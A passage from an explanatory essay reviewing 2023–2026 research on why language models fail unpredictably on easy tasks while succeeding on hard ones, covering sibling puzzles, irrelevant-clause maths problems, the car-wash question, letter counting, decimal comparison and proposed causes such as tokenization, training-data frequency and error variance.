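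The numbers support this only weakly. GPT-4 still led at 90%, and its deficit at 99% is small given that each model was tested on 500 pairs of questions. The expectations were also estimates from BERT, because the researchers could not survey people about every pair.

It seems safer to read the last column as a measure of how much people trust the model on questions it gets wrong. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from those questions, so it is close to the average of 1 − b on them. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given the model, on average, roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of both Alpaca and GPT-4. After seeing one answer, people can predict very little about where either model will fail.

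### Errors on questions people find easy

A user could also go by difficulty, trusting a model with easy questions and checking its work on hard ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 32 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. Some were only pretrained, and others were trained further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

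The questions covered addition, anagrams, the locations and sizes of cities, science, and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. The researchers surveyed people about how hard such questions were and scored each one from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. They asked every question in 15 wordings and marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

Within each kind of task, human difficulty was a useful guide, since almost every model did worse as questions got harder for people. This is compatible with Erdil's claim that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty, because he was comparing different kinds of task. Addition with more digits to carry is harder for both people and models, but knowing this doesn't help predict whether a model will find addition harder than anagrams.

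"Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable" found almost no level of difficulty at which people could count on the models to be right. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions, and it was nearly perfect on the easy ones only in science. Larger and more heavily trained models gave more right answers overall and were less sensitive to wording, so "less reliable" in the title refers to how predictable their errors are.

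Models also began to fail differently. Early ones often produced something that was not an answer, while later ones gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and GPT-4 hardly ever avoided a question. Zhou and colleagues measured this change with a ratio almost the same as Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate. Models did not avoid hard questions much more often than easy ones.

The early models' "avoidance" should not be read as modesty, since it included off-topic text, though such text is easy to spot. In a second survey, people judged whether models' answers were correct, and they often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

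These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. These examples show that the problem persisted in late 2024, but not how common it was, because they were collected for being failures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives a 2026 example in which GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets one school maths problem wrong. The problem is something of a trick question that people get wrong too, so it is weak evidence about easy questions.

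There is better evidence that models have changed how often they abstain. The shift from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly has reversed in at least one leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which has a low hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's test, but not in Claude Fable 5.1, whose rate is high.

### When the user knows only the average

The people in these studies may have been poor judges. Gans (2026) instead models how a fully rational user should behave if they know how good an AI is on average but can't see its blind spots.

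This is the full version of the model behind his bridge example. The right answer drifts randomly along the line of tasks, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are. There are λ known points per unit of length, placed at random. The user knows λ, perhaps from a benchmark, but not where the points are.

The average gap between known points is 1/λ. As with the bridge, the average gap around a user's task is longer, in this case 2/λ. The expected squared error within a gap of length X averages X/6, so across all the user's tasks it is

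(2/λ) / 6 = 1/(3λ).

Gans sets the value of using the AI on a task at 1 − error/q, where q is the error at which the user breaks even. This break-even error is low when mistakes are serious or hard to check. Someone who must use the AI for every task or none should use it if its average error, 1/(3λ), is no more than q.

Suppose q is 1 and the average gap is 4. A user who overlooks the effect of long gaps will estimate the error at 4/6, or 0.67, and adopt the AI. The error on their tasks actually averages 4/3, or 1.33, so they lose 0.33 per task.

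Trying the AI out helps less than one might hope, because users can't infer from a perfect answer on one task how large the error will be on a nearby one. Suppose a user asks about a known point, gets a perfect answer, and then tries a task 2 units away. If the next known point is also 2 units away, at the task itself, there will be no error. If it is 8 units away, the expected error on the task is 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. Gans also models users who learn from experience where an AI is reliable, and finds that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes sharply between them.

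The next table applies his formulas to four AIs of increasing quality, keeping q at 1. The last column is for a user who can see the expected error on each task beforehand and uses the AI only when that error is below 1.

| Average gap | Average error | Tasks with expected error above 1 | Value per task, all or nothing | Value per task, choosing each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 65% | 0 | 0.18 |
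| 3 | 1 | 38% | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A user who must adopt the AI for every task or none gets no benefit when the average gap falls from 6 to 3, because the AI is still not worth adopting. Even the worst AI helps a user who can choose which tasks to give it. With the best AI, so few bad tasks remain that knowing which ones they are helps very little.

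Better average quality helps a good deal in this model. Adding known points never increases the expected error on any task, and the share of tasks over the limit falls from 65% to 1%.

Adding known points does not make the gaps less uneven relative to their average, so Gans expects odd failures to persist. But his formulas imply that such failures become rare for a user whose work stays the same. They persist if people respond to better models by giving them work where mistakes do more harm. For example, if the number of known points doubles but the limit q halves, the share of tasks over the limit does not change.

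The model assumes that known points are equally dense everywhere, but real training data covers some subjects far better than others. It also rules out the possibility that a new version is worse than the old one at something.

To learn where a model is reliable, a user first has to know which tasks are similar for the model, and tasks that look similar to a person may not be. In one of Vafa and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 correctly tracked which positions the players in a football team had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question. People who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

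## Failures on easy tasks beside success on hard ones, 2023–2026

In July 2024, a small model called NuminaMath-7B won a competition for AI systems by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level maths problems. Researchers then asked it how many sisters a girl's brother has, and it almost never got the answer right. Such an error could also come from an ambiguous question, a weak model or chance in a single run. The more useful studies therefore repeat a question many times, change its details, and check whether people can answer it.

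### The sisters of Alice's brother

If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The answer is seven, Alice and her six sisters. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, gave leading models this problem with four pairs of numbers and three styles of instruction, and ran each combination at least 30 times. GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%. Only two other models got above 30%, and several never answered correctly.

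Success also depended on the numbers in the problem. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. The usual mistake was to give the number of Alice's sisters, which leaves out Alice. With one brother and four sisters, GPT-4o made this mistake more often than it answered correctly, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped.

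To find out which step went wrong, the researchers asked other questions about the same family. Most models, including some that had scored zero, were right nearly every time when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total, which is also the answer to the original question. The models could therefore read the description, add, and count Alice as a girl, but they often left her out when asked about her brother's sisters.

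Solving the problem requires assuming that all the children have the same parents. To remove that ambiguity, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about male and female friends, in which everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Scores still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem. The researchers describe the original problem as easy for adults and arguably for children, but their main results include no human scores. Even so, adults seem unlikely to get it right with one brother and wrong with four.

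Reasoning models did better. OpenAI's o1-preview solved the sibling problem and a harder one about cousins almost every time. Another problem describes two circles of colleagues, one around Alice and one around Bob, with a woman, Matilda, who belongs to both, and asks how many female colleagues Matilda has. OpenAI's later o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time when Alice had one female colleague, but less than 10% of the time when Alice had six.

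The correct answers are two and seven. Bob has two female colleagues, so a model that used only the information about his circle would answer "two" and be right by accident in the first case. This may explain part of the gap, but not the failure to answer "seven" in the second.

### Five small kiwis

GSM8K is a set of school maths problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024, the best models scored about 95% on it, but Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that some models had seen the test questions in training. For *GSM-Symbolic*, the researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 of the questions into templates and made 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

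In one arithmetic word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
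|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the strongest models. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions, which might be a sign of contamination. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop is not statistically significant under their critics' preferred assumptions.

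The irrelevant clause hurt performance much more. Several models did little better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the clause, although some others improved a lot.

The study suggests that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. Subtracting the small kiwis fits this explanation, because solving a school problem usually requires all the numbers in it. However, simple memorisation of the questions does not explain GPT-4o's steady 95%. The irrelevant clause also lowered o1-preview's score by only about 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o, so the weakness shrank from one OpenAI model to the next.

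The study gives no scores for people, and a pupil who expects every number to matter might also subtract the kiwis. Some of the questions can also be read in more than one way. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the comparison, which is wrong but not absurd. The newest model in the study came out in September 2024, so these scores don't show how current models would do.

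### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A few exam questions can test whether people understand a concept because people misunderstand concepts in regular ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same error when defining one and when writing one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a test is valid for a model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

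"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with f* as the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a good test for people if the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of S is f* itself. A model can agree with f* on S and still differ from it on other examples. This is called potemkin understanding, after the villages of empty façades. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce one, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

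"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still gave the wrong answer to just over a quarter of the questions about whether something was an example of it. They also failed 40% of the time at both writing and editing examples. The paper reports the rate for identifying examples as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

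Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had slightly wrong but consistent ideas of concepts, or no consistent ideas at all. They had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so consistency did not guarantee that a model could use the concepts.

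The study's weak point is its comparison with people, because it gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make but does not measure how often people make mistakes on the same tasks. Some of the tasks look hard. For the psychology concepts, models had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with the experts about whether a post shows it.

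Students can also recite definitions they cannot use, so a definition alone may be a poor test even for people. The researchers therefore tried a stricter test, which also required a model to classify several examples correctly. Models that passed it were only modestly more likely to get ten further questions right. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a person who is right 95% of the time would achieve it only 60% of the time (0.95^10).

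### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car. "The car wash is 50 meters away," he wrote. "Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), even though he needed to drive to get the car there.

Opper, an AI software company, repeated the test on a larger scale in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven models chose driving on the first run, but only five did so in all ten further runs. GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten. GLM-4.7, which had been wrong on the first run, was right in six, so a single run was not a reliable measure of either model.

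Many people objected that humans would fail too, so Opper had a survey firm put the same choice to 10,000 people. Only 71.5% said "drive", about the same rate as GPT-5 and a higher rate than 48 of the 53 models. The firm collects answers through short surveys in mobile apps, so some people probably tapped an answer without much thought. Others may have assumed the car was already at the car wash.

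Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated how models arrive at this answer. They took seven models with public weights, including four sizes of Qwen3, and read off the probabilities that the models gave to each option. The score for a question is

s = ln(probability of "walk") − ln(probability of "drive"),

so a positive score means that the model favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings that the researchers tried. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 to 13.8, which means that walking was between nine times and about a million times as probable as driving. Including similar questions about filling the tank and replacing a flat tyre, the six models were right on only 9 of 108 prompts.

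The researchers then changed either the distance or the goal in the car-wash question to see which mattered more. With contradictory replacements, the distance affected the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal did, depending on the model. With neutral replacements, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 19. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result only as a sign that distance matters more, and do not rely on the exact ratio.

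Their stronger evidence comes from varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and comparing the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that understood that the car must be at the car wash would favour driving at every distance. What they found in all seven models was closer to

s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee shop, distance) + δ,

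where δ is a roughly constant negative number. The need to bring the car makes driving more probable, but distance still affects the answer in the same way as for coffee. The six failing models switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, usually gave the right answer, but the same formula applied to it. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was +0.9. For the car wash, adding a δ of about −2.5 lowered the score to roughly −1.6, so the model chose driving. It was right mainly because its coffee-shop score favoured walking only slightly.

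This method makes a model answer at once, without a chain of thought, and none of the seven was a leading commercial model. In July 2026, Li and colleagues therefore also tested ten models, including several leading ones, with their usual reasoning settings. The test used 100 pairs of questions, and the two questions in each pair differed by about a word. One pair replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp, which changes the sensible choice. Five people judged every question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each answer. This largely answers the objection about ambiguous wording.

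| | Acts on the hidden requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it does not apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

A model that always recommended driving would pass the car-wash question but score zero in the last column. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but in 18% of the cases where none applied, it chose as if one did. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. Telling four of the models to think step by step made almost no difference.

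### Reading a clock

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field, reports that the best model scored 50.1% on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. People scored 90.1%. Unlike the irrelevant-clause and definition tests, ClockBench has a human score for comparison.

Reading a clock is harder than it feels to an adult. *Lost in Time* (2025) notes that it draws on spatial skills, working memory and sustained attention. Models may also have had little practice, because clock reading is missing from most of the published training data for models that take images, according to *Molmo and PixMo* (2024). That paper's own Molmo models were trained on a set of clock images created for the project, but they still did worse than a program designed only for reading clocks. A machine can therefore do the task well, and the low scores are a weakness of general-purpose models.

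Newer models may read clocks better than the Index suggests. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and a third reader, ItsAboutTime, to check the time shown on computer-generated clocks, presumably because the researchers expected useful readings. But the check does not measure how well the models read clocks, because a wrong time could come from either the image or the reader.

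### Famous examples and new ones

Models now get many of the well-known examples right, including the decimal comparisons and letter counts that Karpathy collected in 2024. Developers may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the examples may only have entered the training data. Testing models on new examples of the same kind would show which explanation is correct.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, the month after the first version of the sibling study. The model solved three of the four original problems nearly every time, even with Alice replaced by Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues then tested it on a problem they had not yet published. In this one, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is again seven. The model's scores fell sharply on this problem and varied with the numbers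 used in it.

The researchers suspected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had trained on the published problem, so they trained a small Llama model on examples of it. The Llama model's scores rose from about zero to nearly 100% on most versions, but it still did badly on the new problem. This shows that training on a famous example can produce the pattern seen in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though not that Anthropic trained it that way. Such training also cannot explain all the progress, because o1-preview solved both problems.

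The car-wash case shows signs of both kinds of repair. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "drive" in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* and gave the right reason, though this was a single run. Perplexity's Sonar Pro was also right, but its answer, which Opper published, mentions the "AI car wash test" and describes how other models fail it. An answer that draws on an account of the test is not evidence that the model would notice a similar requirement elsewhere.

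The latest models tested on irrelevant clauses and misapplied definitions date from 2024 and early 2025, so these studies don't show whether those weaknesses remain. The evidence on hidden requirements is more recent. *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions where an object has to travel with the person. It attributes the errors to a habit of recommending walking to nearby places, which is usually sensible.

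Ten models showed a similar weakness on Li and colleagues' questions from July 2026. When the hidden requirement was that something be present at the destination, the models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of hidden requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its attempts at the presence questions. One of these questions asks whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

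## Why competence is uneven, 2023–2026

In 2024, most language models said that the letter r appears twice in "strawberry", although it appears three times. The usual explanation is that the model never receives the individual letters. Researchers have also looked for causes in the training text, the tasks developers train on, and chance during a single run. Few of these explanations rule out the others.

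### The r's in "strawberry"

GPT-4o's software splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry", and passes the model a number for each one. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes the error in counting the word's r's to this step. It reports that GPT-4 got the answer right when the user first asked it to list the letters and then to count the r's in the list. o1-preview got it right without being asked to list the letters first, but took about 22 seconds.

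Tokens do not have to hide letters, however. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the letter count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

r's in "strawberry" = 0 in "st" + 1 in "raw" + 2 in "berry" = 3.

A model has a limited vocabulary of tokens, so in principle it could store the letter counts for each token and add them up. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave five models a spelling test and found that the models reliably encoded the spelling of their tokens. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues instead that models learn to predict whole tokens, so they learn a token's letters only if the training text happens to reveal them, and one unknown token is enough to make the total wrong.

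In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to count every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the others in more than half. Errors correlated much more strongly with repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, where 1 would be perfect) than with a word's number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30), and hardly at all with how common the word was. Fu and colleagues conclude that tokenization is not the fundamental problem, which goes a little too far, because the software had split every word into tokens, and a model might encode that "berry" contains an r without encoding how many.

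Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, examined the internals of open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The models had to count letters in a single pass, and the right answer was always one, two or three. They scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1". Yet simple classifiers could read information about the letters from the early and middle layers. By copying representations from one run into another, much as Meng and colleagues had done with facts, the researchers found components in the last layers that made the right answer less likely. In these small models, at least, information about the letters was present but did not determine the answer.

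The way an input is written still affects newer models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured how many repeated items a model can count. One leading model was almost always exact up to 317 items, then failed within a narrow range. Another could count the letter a up to 89 times when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. Across 77 models that can switch reasoning on or off, turning it on gave a median improvement of zero and used 224 times as many tokens. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that all 11 setups it tested failed to extract the letters at given positions in a string.

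### 9.11 and 9.9

The mistake with decimals also involves tokens, but it has a different explanation. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), software often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens finds that 11 is greater than 9. Every digit reaches the model, but it wrongly treats the digits after the point as a whole number. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows a small Qwen model writing out this reasoning about 9.11 and 9.8. The rule is correct in other settings, such as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9.

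Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that models represent a number digit by digit instead of by its value. This fits their observation that wrong answers to sums often have a few wrong digits but are not especially close to the right value.

A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal state contains the information needed for the right one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested whether models could pick the larger of two numbers written in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were correct only 50% to 70% of the time, but simple classifiers identified the larger number from the models' internal states much more accurately. Extra training that improved the internal comparison also improved most models' answers, which is some evidence that the two are connected.

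### Likely answers and common tasks

McCoy and colleagues looked for the cause in pretraining. A model that has learned to predict text should favour probable text, they argued, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. By Bayes' rule,

P(answer | question) is proportional to P(question | answer) × P(answer).

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer and the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the first factor is never perfect. Suppose a coded sentence says that some names were "chanted" for security reasons, and the model's estimate of the first factor is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed". If "changed" is 20 times as likely in ordinary text, "chanted" scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and "changed" scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the model chooses the wrong word. GPT-4 made this error with a very similar sentence.

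The main test used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. Some messages decoded to ordinary sentences, and others to sentences with odd words in a scrambled order.

| Task | Model | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Decode rot-13 | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
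| Swap "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | GPT-4 | 83% | 2% |

The researchers also predicted that rare tasks would be harder than common ones. People often hide spoilers online with rot-13, which shifts each letter 13 places, and shifts of one and three places are also common. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on those three shifts and under 3% on each of the other 22. A shift of 12 requires the same access to letters as a shift of 13, so limited access to letters alone cannot explain the gap. When GPT-4 failed on a rare shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, in one case from *Hamlet*. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so a model can learn a more general method.

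Counting shows a similar effect. When models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often peaked at multiples of ten, which appear more often in text than their neighbours. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found a preference for even numbers. When a list had 11 items, a Qwen model answered "12" 85% of the time.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for a model than others, not that it cannot do them. They did not test people, who also do better on tasks they have practised. The input's probability mattered much less than the answer's probability, except when the models had to recall birthdays.

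The effect partly persisted in o1-preview, a reasoning model that also had training beyond text prediction. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several tests with it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The gap between common and rare tasks nearly closed. For example, the model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. But on a harder sorting test, in which every word began with i, it again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on some rare tasks than on the common versions, even when it got them right. It still did much better when the correct answer was a likely one, as the table shows. These results are for a model from September 2024, and a program that runs code would avoid the problem.

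This explanation is convincing for ciphers because the researchers counted in advance how often each shift appears in web text. It is less informative when someone applies it after a failure, since almost any task a model gets wrong can be called unusual in some way.

### Abilities that software can check

Karpathy attributes the rapid progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 to verifiable rewards. Pretraining does not account for this progress. Developers can use verifiable rewards only where software can check an answer, and no comparable signal exists for a good essay or sound business advice. "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*.

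He contrasts OpenAI's free voice mode, which stumbles on silly questions, with its best paid coding agent, which can spend an hour reorganising a large program. Those are different models, so part of the contrast comes from comparing an old product with a new one rather than two abilities of one system.

Models were bad at counting letters and decoding ciphers, even though one line of code can check either answer. These failures do not refute Karpathy's argument, because developers did not necessarily train models on every task they could check. The argument would be hard to defend if a model practised such a task with automatic checks and barely improved, or if writing and consulting advanced as fast as programming without any comparable check. o1-preview's success with second-letter acronyms could mean that training on checkable problems also helps with tasks outside the training set, in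 which case it would matter less whether each separate task can be checked. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether similar tasks were in the model's training.

Code and mathematics have advantages besides verifiable rewards, including many worked examples online and customers willing to pay. Isolating the effect of verifiable rewards would take an experiment that gives copies of one model the same amount of training, with and without automatic checks. Karpathy's argument is based on where progress has been fast and does not include such a comparison.

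### Learning from text

In an essay for the Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces language models' uneven abilities to how they learn. A model learns by predicting text, whereas people learn by acting on the world, with bodies, curiosity and a stake in what happens. Mitchell argues that any picture of the world a model forms will therefore differ from a person's, and so will its mistakes. She cites Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

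She also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whose point differs from hers. He said current models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". In 2023, he had argued that a network learns about the world and about people by predicting text. A model could learn a great deal this way and still fail to apply it to unfamiliar cases.

Newer models keep closing the gaps without having bodies. o1-preview solved the sibling problems that had defeated GPT-4o, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as people on questions with hidden requirements. These gains are strong evidence against treating any particular failure as permanent. They do not test LeCun and Browning's claim, because developers no longer train leading models on language alone. Many developers also train them on images, and verifiable rewards let a model learn from the results of its own attempts.

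If Mitchell's explanation is right, the worst failures should occur in tasks that involve physical or social experience. The car-wash errors fit, but it is not obvious that a model needs a body to avoid errors with letters and decimals. Sutskever's claim is easier to test, because researchers can train a model on one kind of problem and measure how well it does on a close variant. Nezhurina and colleagues' small Llama model learned one sibling problem and then failed a similar one, as Sutskever would expect. A full test would also need to measure how well people transfer what they learn from the same examples.

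### A puzzle solver that cannot solve the easiest puzzle

Nobody can list everything in a large model's training data, so it is hard to tell whether a given problem was new to the model. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this difficulty by training a small model from scratch on only a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each solution listed a random starting board, then a teacher program's moves, then a full stop to mark the puzzle as solved.

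The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%). It had not memorised them, since there are more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to write the full stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

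Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training boards would probably include none. Every solution in the training text passes through a board one move from the end, so the model was trained on the last move about a million times, but only after a long series of other moves. A person would see the same position whether it came at the start or after those moves.

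This shows that gaps in training data are enough to produce excellent average scores alongside confident failures on the easiest cases. ChatGPT's mistakes may have a different cause, because large models are trained on text about easy and hard versions of most things, and their later training goes beyond imitation.

### Failures that extra examples did not fix

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, a single-author preprint, found failures that more examples did not reliably remove. He trained small networks on a game with five slots and a hidden switch. In each round, four weights fall into the slots, but only the total in the first slot matters. A total of 24 or more turns the switch on, 12 or less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds of a low, middle or high total in the next round:

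- off: ½, ¼, ¼
- on: ¼, ¼, ½.

The networks had to learn these odds without seeing the totals or the switch. On ordinary games they were almost perfect, with an average error of at most 0.0003 bits. On specially constructed games the largest error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and true odds. The two sets of odds are exactly that far apart:

½ × (|½ − ¼| + |¼ − ¼| + |¼ − ½|) = ¼.

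In the worst cases, then, the error was as large as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

In a later set of three runs, the networks misclassified 473 boards. Of these, 433 had a first-slot total within one unit of a cutoff, though only about 4% of all boards do. Extra training on boards at the cutoffs did not consistently fix the errors.

Tsiokos then looked for places where information was getting lost. Some networks had learned to output the totals, mostly correctly, but did not use that output in their predictions. Connecting the output to the predictions reduced the number of misread boards by a factor of 1.3 to 17. The format of the totals also mattered. The networks misread at most two boards when he supplied the exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, but between 10 and 317 when he supplied the same totals as ordinary numbers.

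These results resemble the findings on letters and numbers, where a model's internal state contained information that its answers did not reflect. They also give reason to doubt that gaps in training data explain everything, because the comparisons of connection and input form used identical training games. But some failures remained even when the networks received exact totals, and in a separate check 19 of 42 large errors had no identified cause. The networks had about 40,000 weights, while GPT-3 has over four million times as many, and Tsiokos ran each condition only three times. He says that whether the findings apply to larger systems still has to be tested.

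### Systematic and inconsistent errors

All of these explanations concern errors that a model should repeat. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is repeatable at all. Most of them were in Anthropic's fellowship programme or on its staff. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. For a task that a model passes with probability p, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, this becomes

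1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The "scattered" model described earlier fails one run in ten on every task. Its error on each task is 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its errors are 90% inconsistent. The "blind-spot" model always fails on the same tasks, so its errors are 0% inconsistent.

Researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 at least 30 times on most questions, which covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tended to be harder, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning budget made their errors slightly more consistent, so these results do not show that users should cut reasoning short.

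Larger Qwen3 models made less inconsistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to inconsistency stayed the same or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. This share can rise even as total error falls. For example, if a model's chance of answering a question correctly rises from 0.2 to 0.8, its error falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the share due to inconsistency rises from 20% to 80%.

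Hägele and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the inconsistency arises because small deviations build up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. Averaging is rarely possible when an agent takes actions it cannot undo.

### Where the explanations disagree

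Most of these causes can operate together because they affect different stages of training and use, but they lead to different expectations about what would fix a failure. The table simplifies the causes.

| Suspected cause | Majority vote over several runs | Rewriting the input | Training on the failed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens obscure the input | Little help | Large help | Some help |
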